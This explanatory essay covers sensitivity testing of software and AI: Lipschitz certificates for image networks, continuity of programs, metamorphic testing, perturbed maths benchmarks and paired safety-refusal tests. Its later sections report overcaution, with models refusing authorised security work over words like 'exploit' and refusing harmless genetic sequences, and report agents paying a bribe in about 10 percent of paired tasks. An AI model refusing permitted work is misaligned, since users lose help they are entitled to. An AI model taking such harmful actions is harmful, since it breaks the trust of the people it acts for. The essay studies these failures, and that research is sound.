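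It is hard to find a low value of L. Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of the layers, which are fairly easy to calculate, gives a bound for the whole network. But if each of 20 layers can double a difference, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is too small to be useful. The true bound may be far lower, because the differences that one layer amplifies most are rarely the ones that the next layer amplifies most.

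One solution is to build the network so that no layer can stretch a difference. Each layer then has a bound of 1, and so does the product. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) do this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a set of numbers without changing any distances. Ordinary training would soon make the matrices lose their orthogonality, so the researchers use an update that preserves it, with regular corrections for rounding. They also train the network to produce a large margin between the top two scores, because a bound of 1 is no help if those scores are almost equal.

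Until recently, this method worked only for small networks, most with no more than 32 million weights. Hu and colleagues trained networks with one billion and two billion weights. The next table compares the larger network with two earlier designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The last column counts an image only if the network labels it correctly and can certify the label at the stated radius.

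| Network | Weights | Certified radius | Correct on original images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 (0.141) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| BRONet, trained with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 (0.141) | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, and the larger-radius network labels far fewer of the original images correctly. Network size helped most at a radius of 1. At the smaller radius, LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of a network with less than a twentieth as many weights, though that network had extra training data. On CIFAR-10, a much easier image collection with ten labels, a LipNeXt network with 512 million weights certified 81.7 percent of images correctly at a radius of 36/255.

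An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the certified radius may be well below the distance at which the label changes. Other methods can sometimes do better, but they need more computation. A complete verifier either finds a perturbation that changes the label or proves that none exists, but Brau and colleagues note that this problem is too hard to solve quickly for networks of a useful size. Randomised smoothing uses sampling. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, takes a majority vote of the classifier's labels and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. It works with almost any classifier, but has to run it many times for each input.

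LipNeXt also avoids attention, the operation that lets each part of an input draw on the others in the transformers behind today's language models. Attention has no simple Lipschitz bound, so Hu and colleagues replaced it with an operation that shifts some of the numbers to neighbouring positions in the image. Their result with a two-billion-weight model therefore does not show that a language model of the same size can be certified.

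The perturbations are also very small. On this scale, each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has about 150,000 of these values. Brightening them all by one step moves the image a distance of about 1.5, which is more than the larger certified radius.

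## Why expect a small change in input to make only a small change in output?

A sensitivity test treats a large change in output as a sign of trouble, even when nobody knows the right output. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

- The original and perturbed inputs are close in a way that matters to the task.
- Inputs that are close in this way have right answers that are close.
- So if the system's two answers are far apart, at least one of them is wrong.

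Suppose a system recommends 400 mg of a drug for one patient and 1,000 mg for another who is almost identical, and the right doses for the two differ by at most 50 mg. The recommendations differ by 600 mg, so the system's two errors add up to at least 550 mg, and at least one dose is wrong by 275 mg or more. The tester has found a serious error without knowing either right dose, but doesn't know which patient is in danger.

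Rushby's warning about a predisposition in favour of continuity applies to the premise about right answers. Machine learning depends on a similar premise. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the hope that a system that works correctly on its training examples will also do so on all similar ones.

### Who decides what counts as close?

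A tester has to choose a measure of distance before calling two inputs close. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) defines one for every data type in a small programming language. The distance between two numbers is their difference. The distance between two lists of the same length is the largest difference between corresponding items, and lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart. These conventions are reasonable, but a tester could choose others and reach a different conclusion about the same program.

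A nurse could easily get temperature readings of 37.9 and 38.1 degrees from the same patient within a few minutes. The difference matters little for judging how ill the patient is, but it affects whether the patient meets a clinical trial's written entry requirement of 38.0.

The size of a change is harder to measure in language. Deleting one word turns "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" into "The patient is allergic to penicillin." Turning the original into "The patient has no penicillin allergy," which means the same thing, takes five single-word changes. A tester who counted changed words would rate the dangerous change as smaller than the harmless one.

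A mechanical definition of closeness, such as "within 0.1" or "one word different", makes perturbations easy to generate, but it doesn't guarantee that close inputs should have close answers. The tester could instead count two inputs as close only if an expert says they should have similar answers. The premise about right answers would then be true by definition, but the expert would have to judge every pair, so the test would save experts much less time.

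Ng and Abramson found the same difficulty with changes to the system itself. A pure rule has no number attached, so its IF part either leads to its THEN part or does not. They wrote that "minor" changes to such a rule are "almost impossible to define", and that sensitivity analyses of expert systems were rare mainly because few systems were suited to them. Most designers added numbers to their rules because pure rules could not represent enough of what experts knew. The numbers also gave testers something to change slightly, although Pathfinder's two opposite results show that testers still have to choose the scale.

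### How smooth do the right answers have to be?

A function is continuous at an input if we can keep the change in output within any limit, however tight, by making the change in input small enough. A continuous function can still turn a small change in input into a large change in output. For example, eˣ is continuous everywhere, yet raising x from 10 to 10.1 raises the output from about 22,026 to about 24,343.

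The Lipschitz condition, which the certificates for neural networks rely on, is stronger than continuity because it limits the change in output to a fixed multiple, K, of the change in input. *Proving Programs Robust*, a 2011 paper, uses K as its measure of a program's robustness. A sensitivity test needs the right answers to roughly satisfy this condition with a modest K. It doesn't strictly need continuity, since rounding a bill to the nearest cent creates a jump at every half cent without making the bill fragile.

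Whether a small change in input should make only a small change in the right answer depends on the problem, and often on which output the tester looks at. The table gives examples from Chaudhuri and colleagues, where N is the number of roads or items.

| Problem | Perturbation | Effect on the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Each number changes by at most 1 | Each place in the sorted list changes by at most 1 |
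| Length of the shortest route | Each road's length changes by at most 1 | The length changes by at most N |
| The shortest route itself | Each road's length changes by at most 1 | The whole route may change |
| Most valuable set of items within a budget | Each item's value changes by at most 1 | The total value changes by at most N |
| Most valuable set of items within a budget | An item's cost or the budget changes slightly | The total value may jump |

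A route planner has to choose between a 10.0 km route and a 10.1 km route to the same town. If roadworks add 0.2 km to the first, the shortest distance rises only to 10.1 km, but the planner recommends a completely different route. A tester would therefore find the planner stable when comparing distances but fragile when comparing routes. The change of route matters little here, because a driver who kept to the old one would travel only 0.1 km further than necessary.

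The budget problem can have a more serious jump. Suppose we have a budget of 10 and two items to choose from. The first costs 6 and is worth 50, and the second costs 4 and is worth 40, so we can buy both for a total value of 90. If the second item's price rises to 4.01, we can no longer afford both, and the best total value falls to 50. The premise that a small change in input makes only a small change in the right answer is false here. A correct program has to report the fall, so the large change in output isn't evidence of an error.

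### Why every useful classifier jumps somewhere

Many AI systems choose from a few separate answers, such as "treat" and "don't treat". If the inputs form a connected space, one not split into pieces with gaps between them, such a system can be continuous everywhere only if it always gives the same answer.

If a system's only input is a temperature, and it answers "don't treat" at 36 degrees and "treat" at 40, it must jump from one answer to the other somewhere in between. Whichever answer it gives at 38, the answers differ at the two ends of either the interval from 36 to 38 or the one from 38 to 40. Repeatedly halving the interval and keeping a half whose ends have different answers closes in on a single temperature. If the system were continuous there, it would give the same answer at all temperatures close enough to that one, because there is no answer between "treat" and "don't treat".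 But the ends of the intervals have different answers however short the intervals get, so the system jumps at that temperature.

Testers can also use the method in the proof to find a jump. Halving the interval ten times narrows it from 4 degrees to about 0.004. If a system has many numerical inputs, the tester can start with two cases that have different answers and move in a straight line from one to the other, changing all the inputs in proportion. The same halving then finds a jump on that line, although there may be others.

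Rounding the inputs does not prevent jumps in the output. A thermometer that reads in tenths of a degree has 40 steps between 36 and 40, and if the answers at those two temperatures differ, the answer must change on at least one step. Under the definition Chaudhuri and colleagues use, a program is always continuous in an input that takes only whole numbers, because the only arbitrarily small change to a whole number is no change at all. That result is no use to a tester, who needs to know how much the output changes at the next whole number.

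A designer can add a third answer, "ask a physician", for temperatures near the boundary. The output then jumps at two temperatures instead of one, but each jump may do less harm than a direct jump from "don't treat" to "treat". A system that reports a probability can avoid jumps, but whoever uses the probability must still decide whether to treat.

A tester therefore cannot reasonably demand that a classifier never change its answer when the input changes slightly. It is more useful to ask where the answer changes and how many real cases fall near those points.

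### Buridan's ass

A physical device may not be able to jump from 0 to 1 as a mathematical function can. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, bases this argument on an old puzzle about an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

If the bales are at positions 0 and 1, an ass that starts at either position stays there to eat. If the laws of physics are continuous, the ass's position after any fixed time is a continuous function of where it started. For any time limit, some starting positions must therefore leave it between the bales. Lamport concludes that no mechanism can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. Close to the boundary between decisions, it may take longer than the time allowed or end up somewhere in between.

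Adding a rule for doubtful cases, as people often suggest, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a driver at a railway crossing stops whenever he can't decide whether there is time to cross. He must then decide whether he can decide, and that decision has borderline cases too. Random disturbance doesn't remove the problem either. Vibration makes it hard to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but if the ball lands there by chance, vibration is as likely to keep it up as to knock it off.

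Lamport's argument depends on continuity in physics, and he admits he has no general proof that its conclusion holds under quantum mechanics. But computer engineers have met the problem in practice. Suppose a computer represents 0 by zero volts and 1 by five, and checks a signal from another device while the signal is changing. It may read 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as 0 and others as 1. Engineers overlooked this for years because they did not believe their circuits could produce a value halfway between 0 and 1. Modern designs allow extra time for the circuit to settle on 0 or 1, and the chance that it is still unsettled falls exponentially with the time allowed.

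Small changes in voltage don't flip most decisions inside a computer. A stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer reads it only when it is steady. The circuit that tells 0 from 1 still has a boundary, but it lies in the gap between those ranges, where no inputs fall. A classifier could be protected in the same way if its real cases formed two well-separated groups.

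Lamport suspects that perception works the same way as these decisions, since it turns a continuous pattern of light into "chair", "table" or "dog". An image classifier has the same task, and the range of possible images has no obvious gap.

He also observes that indecision arises where either decision would be acceptable. A careful driver hesitates in front of an approaching train only if he could cross safely and waiting would also be reasonable. This weakens the conclusion that one of two distant answers must be wrong, which assumes that each input has a single right answer. If waiting and crossing are both acceptable, a system that waits in one case and crosses in an almost identical one has made no mistake. The same applies when two drugs would treat a patient equally well. The tester has found an arbitrary choice, which the user may want to know about but nobody needs to fix.

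### How many cases fall near a jump

Suppose a rule flags a fever at 38.0 degrees or above, and a tester raises every patient's reading by 0.1. If the thermometer reads in tenths, only patients at 37.9 cross the cut-off. At a hospital where 30 of 1,000 patients have that reading, the flip rate (the share of cases whose answer changes) is 3 percent. At a clinic for routine check-ups, the same rule might have a flip rate of 0.2 percent. The flip rate therefore depends on the cases as well as the system, and a tester who measured it at the clinic would badly underestimate it for the hospital.

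A MYCIN rule's contribution jumps by design when its premise certainty passes 0.2, a threshold the developers added to cut short unpromising searches. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* calls this threshold a "discontinuity in the evaluation function". For a rule with a factor of 0.8, a premise certainty of 0.20 contributes nothing and one of 0.21 contributes 0.168. The jump is modest, and 0.168 is too small to pass the next threshold without other support. Only MYCIN's negative conditions make the jump much larger.

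The location of the jump is more worrying than its size, because the threshold of 0.2 was also one of MYCIN's most common factors. If a rule with that factor and a premise known with certainty leaves its conclusion at 0.20, another rule has to contribute only 0.01 to raise it to 0.208, which passes.

Moving the threshold might not have helped for long, because rule authors apparently chose 0.2 with the threshold in mind and could have done the same with a new one. The developers later considered letting individual rules, or rules about how to use other rules, set the threshold, but they never built this.

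### Can testers trust the gaps between tests?

The continuity assumption matters well beyond sensitivity tests. An engineer who finds that a beam holds at 10 tonnes and at 20 will normally expect it to hold at 15, and software testers would like to reason the same way.

David Parnas, a software engineer, argued that engineers cannot rely on a small change in a program's input to make only a small change in its output. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the United States on computing for missile defence, and he explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). Traditional engineers, he wrote, build analog systems, whose behaviour they can describe with continuous functions. Such systems "can contain no hidden surprises" because small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, since the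 exponential function is continuous but a small change in a large input can change its output greatly. Still, the claim fairly describes a well-designed amplifier within its normal range.

Early digital devices were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has far more states, but much of it is many copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of states and little repetition, and the functions that describe it are not continuous. Parnas thought better technology would never remove this difference. He recommended dividing software into small modules and using logic instead of continuous mathematics, but did not expect either to solve the problem soon.

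Parnas's argument applies directly to rule-based systems. Rushby quotes a passage in which Parnas describes programmers who add a new rule whenever they find a case the old rules do not handle. Each new rule can create another boundary, often in a place nobody has tested.

Demillo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, gave a short proof that seems to contradict Parnas. They showed that for any software system described as a set of discrete states and transitions, some smooth continuous function agrees with it on every legal state. But this gives a tester little reassurance, because the function can be as steep as it needs to be. We can draw a smooth curve through a row of separate dots even if one dot is at 0 and the next is at 1,000. A tester could predict an untested state from its neighbours only if the slope were limited.

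In *Continuity in Software Systems* (2002), Dick Hamlet objected that many applications, such as the budget problem, are discontinuous by nature, so it makes no sense to blame their unreliability on a lack of continuity.

Chaudhuri and colleagues answered Parnas by showing that many ordinary programs are continuous, even though they contain branches of the form "if B, do this; otherwise do that". A tiny change in input can switch a program from one branch to the other. Sorting programs have many such branches. When a program sorts the list 4.0, 4.2, it leaves the numbers in place. If the first number rises to 4.3, the program takes a different branch and swaps them, giving 4.2, 4.3. The input has changed by 0.3, but the first number in the sorted list has risen by only 0.2 and the second by 0.1.

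Their method for proving continuity uses this observation. It first proves that each branch is continuous, then finds the inputs where a tiny change could switch the program between branches, and checks that both branches give the same result there. The absolute value of x passes because one branch returns x, the other returns -x, and both are 0 when x is 0. MYCIN's threshold fails because, at a premise certainty of 0.2, a rule with a factor of 0.8 contributes nothing on one branch and would contribute 0.16 on the other.

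A developer could use the result of this check to repair the rule, making its contribution rise in a straight line from 0 at a premise certainty of 0.2 to 0.8 at a certainty of 1. A certainty of 0.21 would then contribute 0.01 instead of 0.168, and the program could still skip premises at or below the threshold. However, moderately certain premises would count for less. At a certainty of 0.6, for example, the contribution would fall from 0.48 to 0.40, so the rules' authors might have to reconsider their factors.

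The group's earlier paper, *Continuity Analysis of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2010), introduced the method for uses such as controllers that rely on slightly unreliable sensors. The method never certifies a discontinuous program, but it can fail to certify a continuous one.

*Technical Perspective*, a short introduction to the 2012 paper, suggests why testing works as well as it does. A program that computes the right square root for 10, 100 and 1,000 could still return anything for 500. In practice, programmers prefer ideas that are easy to reason about, so they tend to write continuous programs. This explanation is plausible for a square root program but less so for hundreds of rules that several experts wrote at different times.

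Instead of trusting the programmer, testers can sometimes prove something about how the program behaves between test points. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) combine tests with an analysis showing that a function is monotonic, meaning its output never reverses direction as its input rises. Suppose we know that a square-root program's output never falls as its input rises, and that it returns 10 for 100 and 11 for 121 in tests. Its output for any number in between must lie between 10 and 11, so no error there can be larger than 1. More closely spaced tests would lower this limit.

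Chaudhuri and colleagues concede that complete software systems are rarely continuous, but their method can identify modules that are. If a tester knows that a system's dose calculation satisfies a Lipschitz condition with a small K, a few test points can cover a wide range of inputs. The tester can then use most of the perturbed runs on the parts that choose between treatments, where the output has to jump.

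## When should a small change alter the answer?

Rushby's warning about continuity concerned patients with similar symptoms who need very different diagnoses. But even then, he expected that "some additional corroborating evidence" would be required. Patients with different diseases should usually have records that differ in more than one way, so a system that changes its diagnosis over a single small difference still deserves suspicion.

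Hairy cell leukemia is a hard case for this reply. Ng and Abramson found that Pathfinder diagnoses it from hairy cells alone. If two patients' records differed only in that finding, the right diagnoses would still be different.

Some invented numbers show when one finding is enough. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients has the disease, and that hairy cells appear in 95 percent of those who have it and in 1 in 10,000 of those who don't. A patient with hairy cells has a 99 percent chance of having the disease, and no other evidence is needed. But if the laboratory also reports hairy cells by mistake in 1 of every 200 slides that have none, the chance drops to about 65 percent, because most reports of hairy cells in patients without the disease are now mistakes. A second, independent reading of the slide that agrees with the first raises the chance to nearly 99 percent.

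Rushby's reply therefore works better for the observation than for the disease. A tester who discovers that a diagnosis depends on one entry should ask an expert whether the finding recorded there is decisive. If it is, the sudden change in diagnosis is correct, but the system should probably prompt someone to confirm the entry before acting on it.

### Ignoring a change that matters

A version of Pathfinder that ignored hairy cells would do better in a plain sensitivity test, even though it would miss the disease they indicate. Its diagnosis would stay the same whether or not the pathologist had seen these cells, so a tester who changed that finding would record no fragile outputs. The test penalises only outputs that change, so a program that calls every firm solvent also passes.

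Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this fault excessive invariance. They studied classifiers that read handwritten digits, including some trained to keep the same answer when the image changes slightly. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into what people read as a 5, but the overly invariant classifiers still answer 3.

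Their argument starts from the way designers measure closeness, which is usually by comparing pixels. Take an image of a 3, and let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would read as some other digit. Other images of a 3 may lie further away than ε*. Moving the whole digit slightly to one side, for example, changes many pixels but not what people read. Now suppose the designer trains the classifier to keep its answer within a distance ε:

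- If ε is smaller than ε*, the training does not cover the shifted 3, and the classifier may misread it.
- If ε is larger than ε*, the classifier has to answer 3 for an image that people read as something else.

No choice of ε rules out both faults. A better measure of distance would rule them out, but it would have to place every 3 closer to the original 3 than any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

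Researchers tested how often small changes to an image alter the digit people see in it. They altered test images and asked 40 people to read them. Their program changed each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this changed the digit people saw in 37 of 100 images. One of the researchers edited another 50 images by hand and changed the digit people saw in 88 percent of them. On the images the program had successfully changed, an ordinary classifier agreed with the human readers 51 percent of the time. Binary-ABS, a classifier that resists changes of this size well by the usual measure, agreed with them only 8 percent of the time.

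Even a classifier with a certificate of stability often mislabeled the altered images. The certificate was a proof that it would label at least 87 percent of the standard test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered images, it gave the original image's label 96 percent of the time, but its labels matched the human readers' on only 63 percent. On the hand-edited images, they matched on 12 percent. The proof was sound, but it was based on the original labels, even for images that had become a different digit.

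This fault does not show up in ordinary accuracy scores because the test digits are centred and cleaned. Among such digits, a crude cue like the number of bright pixels can help identify an 8, even after large perturbations. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but classifiers trained against large perturbations still did worse on the altered images than the ordinary classifier did. All of these measurements come from simple digits because in 2020 researchers could not yet make classifiers for richer images resist large changes.

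### Stating the expected relation first

A tester can catch both faults by writing down, before the test, whether the second output should be the same as the first, different, no higher or no lower. For a system that recommends a drug and a dose, the list of expected results might begin like this:

| Change to the patient's record | Expected relation | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The same findings appear in a different order | Same drug and dose | Either one changes |
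| The kidneys, which clear the drug, work less well | Dose no higher | The dose rises |
| The patient turns out to be allergic to the drug | Different drug | The drug stays the same |

A plain sensitivity test would pass the fault in the last row and flag a lower dose for the patient with failing kidneys. Writing the relation down before running the test matters because a tester who has already seen both outputs can usually think of a reason for either.

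Software testers call this method metamorphic testing and the expected relation a metamorphic relation. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to check. A tester may not know the shortest route between two towns, but does know that doubling the length of every road should double the shortest distance. Metamorphic testing lets the relation depend on the change, whereas Rushby's test uses one loose relation, "similar input, similar output", for every case.

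CheckList, a method for testing language software published in 2020 by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, includes two kinds of test that change an input slightly. In an invariance test, the change should not affect the prediction. Replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline is an example. In a directional test, the change should move the output a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, adding an insult to the end of the complaint should not make the software rate it as more positive. Both tests compare the outputs before and after the change, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct rating for either version of the complaint.

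Contrast sets, proposed by Matt Gardner and colleagues, are a stricter test than a directional relation. People who know a dataset well make small edits to its test items, usually so that the right answer changes, and record the right answer to each edited version. A system has to get both the original and the edited versions right. Making these edits requires some of the expert labour that Rushby's method was meant to save.

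Scoring the original and edited versions as a pair reveals when a system ignores the edits. If an edit reverses the right answer and the system gives the same answer to both versions, it gets only one of them right. A system that does this every time would score 50 percent on the individual items but fail every pair.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) questions whether pair scores add much in practice. On published pairs, the share of pairs that each language model got entirely right was within 0.008 of the product of its accuracies on the two sides. DeepSeek, for example, was right on 95.5 percent of the reviews on one side of a paired set and 92.0 percent on the other. The product is 87.9 percent, and DeepSeek got both reviews right in 87.7 percent of pairs. However, with accuracies this high, the pair score could not have been below 87.5 percent, so its closeness to the product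 is little evidence of how the errors were related.

The failed pairs are more informative than the score. These figures imply that DeepSeek hardly ever got both reviews wrong and got exactly one right in about 12 percent of pairs. If it had to choose between "positive" and "negative", it gave both reviews in each of those pairs the same label, even though their meanings were opposite.

The expected relation can come from a developer's own claims about a model instead of from an expert. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LEST, a tool that takes it from claims in the system card, the document in which a developer reports how a model behaves. LEST matches a claim with requests from an existing safety benchmark, generates variants of those requests and compares the model's responses. This holds developers to their own statements, but it cannot test behaviour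 that the system card leaves out.

### Small edits that break the method

Changing a few words of a mathematics problem can leave its solution method intact or make it useless. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from this difference, using 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each problem. The original method still works after the simple edit, which usually changes a number, but fails after the hard edit. Both edits had to be as small as possible and change the final answer, and a second person checked each new answer.

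In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three were in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter was sitting next to both the first and the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but the one in the middle must also present second. This is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts at this problem.

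A tester could not have told from the wording alone which edits were serious. When the researchers used each edited problem as a search query among the 279 originals, the search nearly always ranked its own original first, whether the edit was simple or hard. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, for six of their 18 models.

| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
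|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Both o1-mini and o1-preview lost about 15 points on the hard edits, but a tester who had tried only the simple edits would have found them completely stable.

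That loss can't be attributed entirely to models missing the edit, because the new problems also require more advanced mathematics. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard edits make the problems somewhat more complex. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, all to hard versions of problems the model could otherwise solve. They judged that 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying a remembered method or assumption that no longer fitted. With only 20 solutions, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost two thirds.

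The results also show that checking only whether the answer changed is a weak test. For all but three of the models, fewer than a tenth of the wrong answers to hard versions matched the answer to the original problem, so this check would have missed the rest. MATH-Perturb could catch them because its editors had worked out the right answer to every version.

Huang and colleagues then showed the models the original problem and its solution before giving them the edited one. This helped nearly all of them with the simple edits. On the hard edits, it helped the models solve some problems they had failed before but caused them to fail others they had solved, and the net gain for most models was under five points. All 18 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are better evidence for the test's design than for how current models would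 do.

### Harmless and harmful requests that look alike

Language models trained to refuse dangerous requests can also refuse safe ones or answer dangerous ones. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) illustrates the contrast with "How can I kill a Python process?" (a running computer program) and "How can I kill a person?" The expected relation is "different", and the tester also knows which of the two the model should refuse. A model that refuses both or answers both has failed to distinguish them.

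The total number of refusals does not show whether a model distinguishes dangerous inputs from harmless ones. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which concerns screening genetic designs for biological dangers, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 94 of 200 sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 89. But Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the 100 sequences that stood in for toxins and 37 of the 100 harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. Both models were supposed to screen the sequences rather than refuse, but Opus 4.8 distinguished the two groups much better.

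Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured separately how well 13 models tell unsafe requests from safe ones and how willing they are to refuse. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones. The two measures are

d' = z(H) - z(F) and c = -½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A model that refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often has a d' of 0. A higher d' means better separation, and a lower c means more refusals of both kinds.

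They kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Some prompts stated a priority vaguely. Others gave explicit conditions, and the most detailed also said what to do when in doubt. Between the vaguest and the most detailed prompts, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d' barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. For a model with those average values, refusals would rise from 75 to 80 percent of unsafe requests and from 4.6 to 5.8 percent of safe ones. The clearer prompts mainly made the models more willing to refuse, but a tester who looked only at the unsafe requests would have mistaken this for better judgment.

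The study is less informative about close pairs than its use of XSTest suggests. Of the 600 unsafe requests in the main comparison, 400 came from HarmBench, a collection with no safe counterparts. The three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each received only 28 to 30 requests because they cost more to run. A language model classified the responses, and its labels matched a human rater's on 72 of the 105 responses checked from those three models.

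Some refusals seem to depend on single words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised did not remove the effect. These models treated an alarming word as decisive, as Pathfinder treats hairy cells, but here the word alone does not justify changing the answer.

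How often a model refuses harmless requests also depends on how the tester writes them. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, with each pair on a shared topic. Models almost never refused a harmless request that stated a protective purpose, such as explaining security measures, so the paper switched to more ambiguous wording, which raised refusals to about 18 to 20 percent. A tester who uses only obviously harmless requests can make almost any model seem good at telling them from harmful ones.

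Developers can also train models on such pairs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs in which both prompts name the same event or institution, but the harmless one asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one asks the model to persuade people. Training on these pairs sharply reduced refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary, while refusals of the targeted harmful prompts stayed high. This method teaches a model which small changes matter, unlike training a classifier to ignore every small change.

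When a model acts through software tools, pairing a harmful request with a harmless one also tests whether the model was capable of the harmful action. *Lumen-bench* (2026) pairs a request to pay a bribe with a request to pay an authorised invoice. A model that does not pay the bribe may have refused, or it may not know how to make a payment. Among 2,733 pairs in which the model completed the harmless task, it took the harmful action in 271, or about 10 percent. The paired tasks differ in more than one detail, so they do not isolate what made the model refuse.

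For some pairs of requests, expecting a model to answer one and refuse the other is too crude. A question about chemistry may come from a student or from someone planning harm, and the wording may not reveal which. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training models to make the content of the reply safe instead of deciding only whether to refuse. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the production model trained this way was safer than its predecessor o3 on ambiguous requests, by 9 percentage points. Such a model may answer both requests in a pair but treat them differently, for example by leaving dangerous details out of one reply. A tester who counts refusals would record a failure, so the expected relation has to specify what each reply may contain.

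## How much variation is too much?

Even a good system will change some answers that should have stayed the same, because every useful classifier has to switch from one answer to another at some boundary, and a small change can move a nearby input across it. To decide whether a system changes too many answers, a tester needs a way to score the changes and a limit for that score.

### Scoring the same runs in different ways

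The simplest score is the flip rate. If the system also produces a graded output, such as a probability, the tester can measure how much that output changed. The two scores can rank systems differently on stability. The table below shows invented results for two systems that estimate the chance that a patient needs treatment and recommend treatment when the estimate is above 0.50. For both systems, the tester makes the same small change to the records of the same five patients.

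| | System A, before and after | System B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.65 |
| Patient 2 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.88, 0.68 |
| Patient 3 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.92, 0.62 |
| Patient 4 | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.25 |
| Patient 5 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.55 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 0% |
| Average change in estimate | 0.02 | 0.26 |

System B is more stable by flip rate, and System A is more stable by average change. A's estimates hardly moved, but two patients' estimates were already so close to the threshold that they crossed it, while B's estimates moved a long way without reaching it.

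The distance from the threshold helps predict what a larger perturbation would do. If doubling the perturbation doubled every change, A would still flip for two patients, but B would flip for four. Patient 5's estimate from B started 0.35 above the threshold and fell by 0.30, which left it only 0.05 above. A tester who reports only B's flip rate of zero would miss this.

A draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical tests of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) says a network has "stability" if its output does not change under a given perturbation, and "sensitivity" if its output stays within a stated range. The second name is unfortunate, since most people would call a system sensitive when its output changes too much.

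The draft also allows a tester to measure the drop in performance, for example by comparing accuracy before and after the perturbation. This comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If a perturbation turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right in 100 cases, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate is 10 percent.

When an output has many parts, a flip rate can be too harsh. Preece, Grossner and Radhakrishnan (1996), in *Validating dynamic properties of rule-based systems*, tested an expert system that fires beams into a closed grid and works out from their paths which squares hide a ball. Its solution can be partly right, but a flip rate counts the whole solution as changed even if a perturbation alters the answer for only one square out of 64. A graded score would count one sixty-fourth of it as changed. This makes a graded score better suited to what Preece and colleagues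 wanted to find, which was the point at which such a system's results become unacceptable as it receives less information.

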